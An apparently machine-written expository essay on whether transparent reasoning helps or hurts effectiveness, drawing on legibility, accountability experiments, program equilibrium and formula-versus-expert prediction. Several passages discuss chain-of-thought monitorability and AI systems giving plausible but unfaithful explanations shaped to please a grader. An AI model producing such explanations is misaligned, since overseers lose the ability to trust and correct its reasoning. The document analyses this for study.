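# Transparent reasoning and effective action in groups and AI systems

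## What are transparent reasoning and effective action, and how can they come apart?

Transparent reasoning means showing outsiders how a person, group or machine reaches its decisions. Action is effective when it achieves its goal. Courts publish opinions, auditors keep files, ministries release minutes, and AI developers read the reasoning their systems write out before answering. People who ask for this openness usually expect it to improve decisions, or at least to expose bad ones. Others suspect that explaining decisions leaves less time and candour for the work itself. Political scientists, philosophers and computer scientists have all written about this, often using the same word for different things.

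### Legible reasoning

Legible reasoning is set out so that an outsider can follow it and could find its errors. The second condition is harder to meet. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI company OpenAI, calls an explanation legible if its reader understands it well enough to spot any possible error, and gives courts' written opinions as a familiar example. *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), a blog essay on checking the claims of non-fiction books, uses a simpler test, which is how easy a claim is to argue with. Its example is an invented figure for English GDP in 1700, given to the last digit, along with the tax records and method behind it. The figure is almost certainly wrong, but a historian could show where, whereas the claim that England was historically rich contains nothing specific to check.

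Legibility is a different property from correctness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores the reasoning that AI systems write, and it gives full marks for legibility to reasoning that is confused or goes down wrong paths, as long as a person can follow it. Because a legible text can still omit a crucial step, the paper adds a separate score for coverage, which measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to arrive at the answer. An outsider needs both legibility and coverage to check the reasoning.

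Whether reasoning is legible also depends on who is reading it. IAASA's *ISA 230* (2023), the Irish regulator's text of the international standard on audit documentation, requires a file from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could understand the work. It defines such an auditor as someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of audit processes, the relevant law, the client's business environment and the accounting issues of its industry. A file can meet this standard even if a shareholder who cannot read a balance sheet finds it opaque. Emmons and colleagues instead define legibility for the person who asked the system the question, given that person's language and level of expertise.

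### Where the word comes from

The present sense of "legible" comes from the Yale political scientist James C. Scott, who described legibility as a central problem in statecraft in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Premodern rulers knew very little about their subjects' wealth, land or even identity. Scott interpreted permanent surnames, standard weights, land registers and planned cities as attempts to arrange society so that officials could record and monitor it from the centre. He gives an example in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call the same road the Durham Road. Locals can learn what they most want to know from the name, which is where the road goes. An ambulance dispatcher can use neither name, because there are several Durham Roads in the neighbouring towns,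 but the road is also marked on state maps as Route 77.

Scott's legibility is a property of what an official looks at, such as a forest, a village or a population, while legible reasoning is a property of an argument. Either can exist without the other. A clear argument can describe a messy situation honestly, and a tidy tax register can serve a policy whose reasons nobody has published. The purposes differ too, because Scott's officials want to tax, conscript and manage, while the reader of an argument wants to find out whether it is sound.

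Two of Scott's observations still apply. He compares official records to abridged maps, which show only the parts of reality that interest officials. He also observes that a record backed by power changes what it records. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for generations. If somebody grades an agent's explanations, the agent has a similar incentive to shape them to the grader's taste. *Epistemic Legibility* borrows Scott's word partly because of this warning, although its author thinks that most discussions would gain from more legibility.

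### Four combinations

Effectiveness is how far an agent, such as a person, committee, firm or AI system, achieves its goal, regardless of the reasons it gives. *Epistemic Legibility* sorts writings by whether they are true and whether they are legible, and finds examples of all four combinations. Agents can be sorted the same way, by whether they get results and whether their reasoning is legible.

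A sound audit combines legible reasoning with good results. HKICPA's *HKSA 230*, the Hong Kong version of the standard, asks that the file record the significant professional judgements behind the conclusions as well as the procedures and the evidence. A second auditor can retrace the work, and the accounts turn out to be accurate. (The standard guarantees only the file. An auditor can document thoroughly and still miss a fraud.)

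A skilled cabinetmaker gets good results without legible reasoning. Her joints hold for decades, but when an apprentice asks why she cut where she did, she can only answer that it looked right. Much of her skill is tacit knowledge, which she can use but cannot fully put into words. *Limits to Legibility*, a reply to *Epistemic Legibility*, gives the similar example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People can read its search through possible moves as a sequence of board positions, but the program also relies on a neural network, a large web of learned numerical connections, which provides no such sequence.

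A well-argued plan can also fail. A café owner plans a second branch using counts of passers-by, rents and profit margins, and the bank checks every figure. But the passers-by are commuters who never stop for coffee, and the branch closes within a year. A careless guess can be neither well argued nor successful, as when a man buys a used car because he likes the colour and it breaks down in a month.

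Single cases like these are weak evidence about anyone's method, because guesses sometimes succeed and good plans sometimes fail through bad luck. Effectiveness has to be judged over a run of decisions, and it is not always obvious how long the run should be. Scott's history of scientific forestry illustrates this. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony measured sample plots, sorted trees into five size classes, calculated the timber in each and drew up tables of sustainable yield. Their successors replanted the forest to fit the tables, with a single species of a single age in straight rows. For nearly a century this gave steady yields at low cost. Then the soil built up by the old forest became depleted, the uniform stands proved vulnerable to disease and storms, and production fell steeply. An inspector visiting after fifty years would have judged the method a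 success. Judgments of effectiveness also depend on whose goals count, since the crown measured timber revenue, while the villagers had used the old forest for fodder, thatch, food and medicine.

### Principals, agents and overseers

Most demands for an explanation arise where one party acts for another. Economists call the first party the agent and the second the principal. A surgeon acts for a patient, managers for shareholders, ministers for voters. The agent normally knows more than the principal. De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010), in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, list what the principal cannot see: the state of the world, and the agent's preferences, competence and actions. The agent can use this advantage to do less work than it promised or to pursue its own ends. An overseer is an outsider who checks the agent's decisions and may correct, reward or stop the agent. The principal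 may be the overseer or leave the task to someone else, as shareholders leave it to auditors.

A principal can also judge the agent by its results without examining its reasoning. Kartik (2014), in a blog essay on organisations, describes delegation as tolerating illegible means in exchange for seeing and controlling the ends better. This is sensible when results arrive soon and are hard to fake. It suits a shop owner better than a patient who will have one operation, or a state whose forest takes a century to fail. For the patient and the state, the reasoning may be the only thing anyone can inspect in time.

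A principal who wants to see inside a decision can ask for transparency of process or transparency of reasons. Transparency of process lets outsiders watch the decision being made, live or through records released later. Transparency of reasons gives them the justification, but not necessarily access to the discussion that led to it. De Fine Licht and Naurin take this distinction from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge and illustrate it with the Swedish parliament. Citizens can hear the arguments for a law in open plenary debates, and clerks record the votes, but the parties have usually settled the outcome beforehand by bargaining behind closed doors.

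Who releases the information also matters. An agent that publishes its own records can arrange what goes into them, but it has no time to prepare when a journalist or whistle-blower releases them. Sweden has had a constitutional principle of public access to official documents since the eighteenth century. But in 1994, a Swedish commission investigating the country's cold-war cooperation with NATO had to go to London for some of the most important papers, because the Stockholm archives did not hold them.

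### Faithful and plausible explanations

An agent can publish a good reason for an action that was not its reason for acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. Suppose a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, but a government introduces it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. If the government publishes the obesity argument, outsiders can check every step and find it sound. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces people, but it is not faithful, because it does not name the considerations that produced the decision.

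How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. The obesity argument is enough to judge the tax, but an overseer needs to know about the shares to predict what the same ministers will do when a low-sugar drink turns out to be harmful. Kirchner and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI systems. An account of how a system reached its answer may be accurate whether the answer is right or wrong, while a legible solution lets a reader verify the answer regardless of how the system found it. For example, if a mathematician guesses a theorem on a hunch and later writes a clean proof, the proof is a poor record of how she reached the theorem but still gives readers good reason to believe it.

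In AI research, the distinction mostly concerns language models. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes an answer one small piece of text at a time. A chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes while working towards the answer. Each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so writing out the reasoning can improve the answer. Developers then train many models further by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the highly rated ones more likely. If the rule scores only the final answer, it does not directly reward reasoning that people can read. Training for readable solutions as well may reduce accuracy somewhat, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax.

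Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausible explanations with faithful ones is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that she believes gives the program's actual reasons. If the explanation is convincing but false, she may be worse off than if she had no explanation. People can't detect the problem by reading the explanation carefully, because anyone who already knew how the program worked would not need the explanation.

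In their other thought experiment, a program answers questions and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though every highlight misdescribes how the program works. So an explanation can be useful without being faithful, and a test that only measures how well users perform will not show whether it is faithful.

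Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable, because any explanation simplifies and so loses information. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. Nobody has a direct measure of faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary by task and model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some writers use "faithfulness" for a different property, agreement between a model's output and the user's input.

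### Three questions in one

Whether transparent reasoning helps an agent reach its goals is three separate questions. For a charitable foundation that must publish its reasons for every grant, they are whether having to explain changes which grants it makes, whether the explanations let outsiders find its mistakes and get them corrected, and whether publishing earns it trust and therefore more donations.

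The duty to explain can change decisions before anyone reads the explanation. The staff may think harder about each application, or they may drop promising but odd ones that would be awkward to defend. Correction requires more. A competent reader must be able to follow the reasoning, take the trouble to do so, and have a way to get objections to people who can act on them. Trust depends on what donors believe about the foundation, so a plausible explanation may earn it as effectively as a faithful one. De Fine Licht and Naurin observe that decision-makers can gain some legitimacy merely by seeming open. But a suspicious principal may dismiss even an honest explanation as empty talk.

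A study of one of these questions may not answer the others, and may even suggest the wrong answer to them. If the foundation's published reasons reveal that its staff misread a budget, outsiders can correct the error, but donors who see it may well trust the foundation less. A survey of donors would then suggest that transparency had failed, even though it had improved the grants.

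## How can showing its reasoning make a group or agent more effective?

An agent that shows its reasoning may get better results for several reasons. Other people can find its mistakes. The agent may think harder before deciding because it expects to explain itself. Others may cooperate with it once they can verify what it will do. Once it has written its method down as a rule, it can also apply it the same way every time. These mechanisms need different conditions, so an arrangement that produces one may not produce the others.

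### Correction by others

Suppose the charitable foundation's staff make the right decision on 80% of applications. A reviewer reads their reasons and can reverse any decision. She reverses 60% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. Out of every 100 applications, she corrects 12 of the 20 wrong decisions and spoils 4 of the 80 right ones, so 88 end up right.

To state the general condition, let *p* be the share of decisions that the agent gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer reverses, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that she reverses. Accuracy after review is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. This is higher than *p* when (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pf*, or, rearranged, when

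*c*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

The right-hand side is the agent's odds of being right, which are 4 to 1 for the foundation. The reviewer helps because she is 12 times as likely to reverse an error as to reverse a correct decision, and 12 is greater than 4. But if the staff were right 95% of the time, their odds would be 19 to 1, and her review would lower their accuracy to 93.25%. She stops being useful once the staff are right about 92% of the time, which is when their odds reach 12 to 1.

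A reviewer who sees only the verdicts has to decide each case afresh. Suppose she would be right 70% of the time on her own, and her mistakes are independent of the staff's. If she imposes her own answers, she reverses 70% of their errors but also 30% of their correct decisions, and accuracy drops from 80% to 70%. She could intervene only when she feels certain, but then she would let more errors through. If she can read the staff's reasons, she can look for a misread budget or a sum that does not add up, and leave the other decisions alone. She does not need to be as good as the staff at choosing grants to do this. Legible reasoning makes review more useful if it raises *c* or lowers *f*.

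In a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer who spots a wrong answer also knows the right one, because it is the other option. With more options, she still has to find the right answer, so *c* should count only the errors she corrects.

Readable reasons do not guarantee a high *c* either. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) warn that peer reviewers may miss errors in draft reports because they share the writers' outlook or because dogmatic superiors have intimidated them. They also quote a 2007 directive that tells American intelligence analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, express their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. Those rules give reviewers something specific to challenge, but they don't help a reviewer who shares the writer's assumptions or thinks that objecting will damage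 her career.

### More careful thought before deciding

Expecting to have to explain a decision can also improve it before any reviewer sees it. Psychologists use the term accountability for the expectation of having to justify one's views to somebody. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces people's systematic errors of judgement, when it has no effect and when it makes the errors worse. The effect depends on who the audience is and when people learn that they will face it.

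Philip Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that accountability improves judgement only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He added that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

These conditions rest on the assumption that people avoid mental effort when they can. Someone who knows what the audience thinks can simply agree with it, and someone who has already taken a position can put their effort into defending it. For a person who has not yet taken a position and does not know what the audience thinks, the safest preparation is to imagine objections from several directions and see whether the view they are considering withstands them.

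Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this by asking 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants expected their answers to remain anonymous. Others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half the participants wrote down their private thoughts on each issue before stating a position, and the other half did so afterwards.

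The researchers scored these notes for integrative complexity, which is how many sides of a question a person recognises and how well the person connects them. A writer who only called the death penalty barbaric got the lowest score, 1. A writer who weighed the victims' point of view against the criminals', and supported execution only for especially vicious crimes with no doubt about guilt, got a 5.

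The results supported the predictions. People who knew their partner's politics moved their stated opinions towards the partner's. The most complex thinking came from people who did not know the partner's views and wrote their notes before taking a position. People who wrote their notes after taking a position mostly justified it. The experimenter had promised everyone that the notes would stay confidential, so the complex ones are less likely to have been written just to impress the partner.

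Complex thinking is not necessarily accurate, though, and an opinion on the death penalty can't be tested for accuracy. Tasks with a correct answer provide better evidence. Tetlock and Kim found in 1987 that people who were held accountable were less overconfident when they predicted other people's personalities. Tetlock and Mellers cite further experiments in which accountability brought people's probability estimates closer to how often events happened and made them take evidence against their own hypothesis more seriously.

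When these conditions are not met, accountability can make people less accurate. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) in which decision-makers increased their spending on a failing policy most when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. *Do the Right Thing* studied account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that their own constituency would find acceptable, even if it was not the most accurate.

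So publishing its reasons won't necessarily lead the foundation to make better grants. If the staff know from the start that strangers with unpredictable opinions will read the reasons, conditions are close to favourable. If they write for a founder whose tastes everyone knows, they have an incentive to fund what he likes. If they draft the reasons after voting, they are defending a decision they have already made.

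### Credible commitment

Showing how one will decide can also change what other people do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3.

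A promise to cooperate does not help if the other player cannot check it. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who let computer programs choose for them, where each program can read the other. In its example, two programmers each decide whether to let the public use some of their disk space. Each wants to keep their own space private while the other shares. They submit their programs to a shared computer. Because a program is also a text file, each one can include an instruction to compare its own text with the other's.

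Suppose both programmers submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The texts match, so both cooperate and earn 3. If one programmer submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the unchanged program defects and the programmer who switched gets at most 1. Neither programmer can gain by switching alone, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. The game is played only once, so this cooperation doesn't depend on the threat of losing future cooperation.

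Tennenholtz extends the result to games with any number of players and finitely many actions. Each player has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest expected payoff that the others can force on that player. Any combination of strategies that gives every player at least this minimum in expectation can be the outcome of a program equilibrium. The programs carry out the agreed strategies if all their texts match. If one player submits a different program, the other programs carry out the strategies that hold that player to the minimum.

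The proof shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that players will reach it. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, since neither programmer can earn more than 1 against such an opponent. Cooperating only with exact copies is also fragile. If two programmers have the same idea but one types an extra space, both programs defect.

Some later designs avoid this by running the other program instead of comparing texts. In a simple version, the program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies the answer. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually reaches a step that cooperates outright, and every earlier step copies that. A program that always defects against this design earns 5 points 1% of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of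 1.04, so cooperating still scores higher. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) finds that programs using simulation cannot reach every outcome that text comparison can unless they share a source of random numbers.

Human groups lack most of what makes this work. In Tennenholtz's model, the text that the other side reads also produces the decision, so the explanation necessarily matches how the decision is made. A committee can publish its decision rule, but outsiders cannot read the members' minds to check whether they will follow it, and the members can change their minds after publication. Two committees also cannot verify that they are exact copies of each other. People instead use contracts, deposits and reputations, which penalize broken promises. These can also support cooperation, but only if someone notices the breach and the penalty is large enough to matter.

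The exact-copy program also does not need legible reasoning in the usual sense. It only checks that two files match, so it would work just as well if no human could follow the code. It does need access to the real decision procedure, which a well-written statement of reasons may not provide.

### Explicit rules

A person can give different answers to the same question on different days, whereas a written formula always gives the same one. Psychologists can therefore use formulas to study how much inconsistency reduces the accuracy of people's predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of making a prediction from the same facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts informally, sometimes with colleagues. In mechanical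 prediction, an equation or other fixed procedure combines them.

Paul Meehl had already compared formulas with experts whose job was to make predictions in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The studies he reviewed favoured the formulas. In 1965 he could find only one example in which the experts had done better, and another psychologist soon disputed it.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a typical case from the University of Oregon, where teachers rated the psychology department's graduate students a few years after admission. The admissions committee's original scores had a correlation of 0.19 with these ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula based on test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college reached 0.38. Dawes then put the three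 measures on a common scale and simply added them up, and the correlation rose to 0.48. (The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year.)

Adding up the measures with equal weights can work better than a fitted formula when there are few past cases, because the fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in those cases and work less well on new ones. Dawes advises having 15 or 20 cases for every measure in the fitted formula.

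He also reports a comparison that isolates the effect of experts' inconsistency. Researchers find the formula that best imitates an expert's past predictions, then use it in the expert's place. The formula captures only the expert's own habits and contains nothing about the true outcomes. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in five studies. The random-weight figures are averages over 10,000 formulas whose weights have random sizes but point in the right direction, so that, for example, better grades always raise the score. The last column shows formulas fitted to real outcomes and tested on new cases.

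| Task | Human judges | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling neurosis from psychosis by a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students predicting other students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students predicting the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Predicting teachers' ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
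| Estimating values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

In every study, the formula did better than the judges it imitated. The usual explanation is that the formula keeps a judge's general policy and removes the noise, such as the effect of a bad mood or an irrelevant detail. But random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, so the judges' sense of how much each measure matters added very little. Their useful contribution was knowing which measures to use and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

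Later reviews found a smaller advantage for statistical prediction. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis). *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners over 56 years and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. An organisation that already has the data and the formula can apply it to thousands of cases at very little cost, so the formula may be worth using even if it is only as accurate as human judgment.

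Writing the rule down can also help a group by separating disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. Dawes retells a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted a new bullet with more power to stop an attacker and civil liberties groups objected to the injuries it would cause. Both sides argued for or against particular bullets and brought in ballistics experts to support their positions. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked the ballistics experts to rate each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim mattered, so the researchers weighted them equally. The resulting choice stopped attackers better than the old bullet and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. The choice of equal weights probably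 mattered little, because all but eight of the bullets were plainly worse than some other bullet, and any sensible weighting would have picked one of the eight.

Defenders of expert judgement reply that experts know things the formula leaves out. An interviewer, for example, may learn that an applicant's one bad year of grades was the year her father was dying. The studies Dawes reviews do not test this objection, because they compare experts and formulas that use the same recorded information. Dawes agrees that formulas depend on people to choose the measures and often to record them. In a study by Einhorn, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. A formula based on the individual features the doctors recorded predicted how long the patients lived, but the doctors' overall ratings of severity did not.

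One can therefore add some of the expert's knowledge to the formula as another measure. For rare facts that no formula anticipates, the expert can override the result, but her overrides must correct more errors than they introduce. If the formula is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, she improves accuracy only if she reverses its errors at more than four times the rate at which she reverses its correct answers. A rare fact such as a dying father may justify an override, but a vague good impression from an interview probably won't. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor abandoned a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although neither Dawes nor the formula's inventor knew of any clinician who had done better. If those errors were obvious, the staff could have kept the formula and overridden it only in those cases.

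## Does having to explain a judgement make the judgement worse?

An expert who overrules a formula may have noticed something it leaves out, but she may be unable to say what. If her employer insists on a reason, she has to think about the case differently to supply one. This might improve her judgement by exposing a gap in her thinking, or worsen it by drawing her attention to whatever is easiest to put into words. Either effect could occur even if nobody rewards or punishes her for the answer.

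### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave tacit knowledge its name. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a friend's face among thousands but usually cannot say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he uses the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. For any given lean, the sharpness of the curve has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Very few cyclists know this rule, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride.

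Polanyi also thought that people can disrupt a skill by attending to its parts. A pianist who shifts her attention from the music to her fingers may get confused and have to stop. This is a stronger claim than that she can't fully describe what she does. If her knowledge is merely hard to describe, her explanation will be incomplete but her playing won't suffer. Explaining does harm only if she has to do it while she plays, or if she starts to play by her own incomplete account.

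### Kulveit and Van Nostrand on legibility

Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, makes the stronger claim about reasoning in his essay *Limits to Legibility*. The part of AlphaGo that people cannot read is its neural network, which contributes something like a feeling, built up over a huge number of games, about how promising a position is. Kulveit points out that engineers could easily modify the program to "explain" this feeling by finding and displaying a few continuations of the game that happened to agree with the network's evaluation. These might convince a human player, who would still have only a superficial understanding of why the program preferred the move.

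Kulveit thinks that people, too, often reach a conclusion through one mental process and produce a justification for it through another. A sign of this is that a person still believes the conclusion after somebody refutes the justification.

Kulveit expects members of a community that insists on legible reasons to invent more justifications and make worse decisions. A Go master who chose only the moves he could best justify would become a much weaker player. People may also abandon a good judgement because they defended it badly. In Kulveit's example, somebody doubts that another person would benefit from *Getting Things Done*, a system for organising one's work. When a friend asks why, he cites research he saw discussed on Twitter. The friend replies that the studies are weak, and the doubter gives in. The friend is right about the studies, but the doubt came from knowing roughly a hundred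 similar people, and neither of them has considered that evidence.

Kulveit would prefer him to admit that he can't explain the feeling, describe the experience behind it and say how often such feelings have been right before. In the essay's model answer, they have been right more than half the time. That figure isn't enough to judge the feelings by, because if the system fails for 60% of the people who try it, someone who always predicted failure would be right 60% of the time without knowing anything about those people.

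The Go analogy also supports some explicit reasoning, because AlphaGo played much better with its search than without it. Kulveit thinks society as a whole would gain from somewhat more transparent reasoning, and objects mainly to making it a rule for everybody.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand's *Epistemic Legibility* is mostly about the people who have to evaluate a claim. If someone gives no reason for a belief, a critic has to imagine and answer every reason that person might have, and may still miss the real one. Many critics will not bother, so vague claims attract less criticism than clear ones.

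Her example is the early advice on covid from the World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control. They argued that the virus was not airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns, and she could not find where this belief came from. A researcher eventually spent dozens or hundreds of hours tracing the number and concluded that it probably came from studies of tuberculosis, which has to get deeper into the lungs than most infections. She argues that outsiders could have found the error much sooner if the agencies had named their source.

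Van Nostrand grants that legibility has drawbacks. It takes time, it can make writing dull, and it shows dishonest people which lies would work on you. Early criticism can also make people drop an idea before they have had time to develop it. She accepts "gut feeling" as a basis for a belief as long as the writer labels it, so Kulveit's model answer would largely satisfy her.

In her reply to Kulveit, she broadly agrees. She relies heavily on legibility and track records when strangers write for a wide audience, but she and her closest friends may spend months working out ideas that none of them can yet justify. She fears that people will avoid criticism by switching between two defences. Someone with unclear arguments appeals to intuition and a good track record, and when a critic shows that the record is poor, replies that past mistakes do not refute the present argument. Each defence can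 be reasonable on its own, but switching between them lets a person keep their claims from ever being checked.

### Explaining to people outside the field

Kulveit's Go master could at least explain himself to other Go players, but many experts have to explain themselves to people without their training. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that this can undermine expertise. He builds on a 2002 lecture by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who warned that people may "massage the truth" when they know that everything they write will become public.

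Nguyen argues that public transparency distorts what experts say or do by pressuring them to give reasons that non-experts can understand. The pressure arises because transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts, and many of the experts' actual reasons are not available to non-experts.

Nguyen describes several degrees of distortion. Under what he calls deception, a doctor acts on trained instinct and then finds a reason that fits the official criteria to put in the paperwork, so her patient gets the same treatment as before. Under limitation, she rules out any treatment she could not justify publicly, but uses her full skill to choose among the rest. Under guidance, she looks for publicly justifiable reasons from the start and bases her decision on them. Nguyen thinks guidance does the most damage, because an expert who deliberates this way reasons like a beginner.

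He takes a historical example from Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers*, about the American Army Corps of Engineers. For over a century the Corps chose its projects by weighing many considerations qualitatively. Members of Congress later accused it of favouring some places over others, and it adopted cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's expected gains and costs in money. Congress could audit the sums more easily than the engineers' judgement. But the method tends to leave out whatever has no price, and the engineers came to use it as their main guide.

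The argument's second step covers two different situations. A climate scientist can fully explain in writing why she trusts a computer model, but most readers lack the statistics to assess her reasons. A skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention from its skin tone, movement and eye contact together, and may have no fuller reasons to give. The climate scientist loses nothing if other climate scientists review her work. Other paediatricians would learn little from the paediatrician's notes, but they could look at the baby themselves. In both cases, an overseer with the right training avoids most of the problem.

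The public then has to trust the overseer. Nguyen observes that regulators may start to serve the industry they regulate, sometimes because they hope to work in it later. If the public demands that the regulators explain themselves too, the same problem arises with them. He sees some hope in a proposal by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. People who know nothing about physics can see that bridges stay up, so they have grounds to trust engineers. Engineers partly understand materials science, so they can vouch for the materials scientists whose work they use, and those scientists can vouch for the physicists in the same way.

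Outsiders could instead let experts work in private and judge them by their results, which works for bridges. Nguyen uses the term "litmus test" for a result that outsiders can recognise as a success, and he warns that they often choose a bad one. For much of its existence, the rating organisation Charity Navigator relied heavily on overhead, the money that a charity spends on its own staff and administration. Low overhead looks efficient to donors, so charities competed to reduce it, and some ended up with too few employees to do their work well. Nguyen thinks that in fields such as art and ethics, even recognising a good result takes expertise.

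He also thinks outsiders should sometimes have a say in the experts' reasoning. A doctor knows more about treatments, but her patient knows more about which risks he would accept to keep playing the violin. Programmers who design software to predict reoffending have to choose between different ideas of fairness, and their training doesn't make them authorities on that.

The argument also depends on what the overseer will accept. If the paediatrician can write "the baby looked ill to me, and I have examined thousands", she doesn't need to invent a reason. And the argument holds only if the tacit part of her judgement makes her more accurate. The studies in which simple formulas matched or beat experts suggest that this is often untrue. When it is untrue, an expert who uses only explicit reasons may be just as accurate, or even more so.

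Most of Nguyen's cases do not isolate the effect of explaining, because the people in them had budgets or reputations at stake. He argues that a public measure can capture people even without formal sanctions, and gives the example of the h-index, a score based on how often other researchers cite a scholar's articles. It motivates many academics even at universities that ignore it. But those academics know that their colleagues can look it up. Separating the effect of explaining from the effect of being judged requires experiments.

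### Experiments on giving reasons

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate several brands of strawberry jam. Some students first analysed why they felt as they did about each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.55 for students who had not analysed their reasons.

In Wilson and Schooler's second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler offer a different explanation for each group. People who look for reasons may notice a poor criterion and then rely on it. For example, a student might mention the lumps in a jam because they are easy to describe, then mark the jam down for them even though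 they hadn't bothered her. People who evaluate many attributes tend to find something good and something bad about every option, so the options seem more alike.

The jam study was small, and it judged students by their agreement with a panel of expert tasters. That standard is questionable, because a student who disagrees with experts about jam for her own breakfast has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that attitudes people form after reflection may even be better informed, so they measured how satisfied people later were with their own choices. Participants chose a poster to take home, and some had to think about their reasons first. Those participants tended to choose a different kind of poster, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with it than the others were with theirs. This is better evidence of harm, at least for choices that depend on personal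 taste.

Eyewitness studies test judgements that have a correct answer. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported that people who described a bank robber's face in writing were later worse at picking him out of a line-up. They called this verbal overshadowing. Later studies found smaller effects, and journals appear to have favoured positive results.

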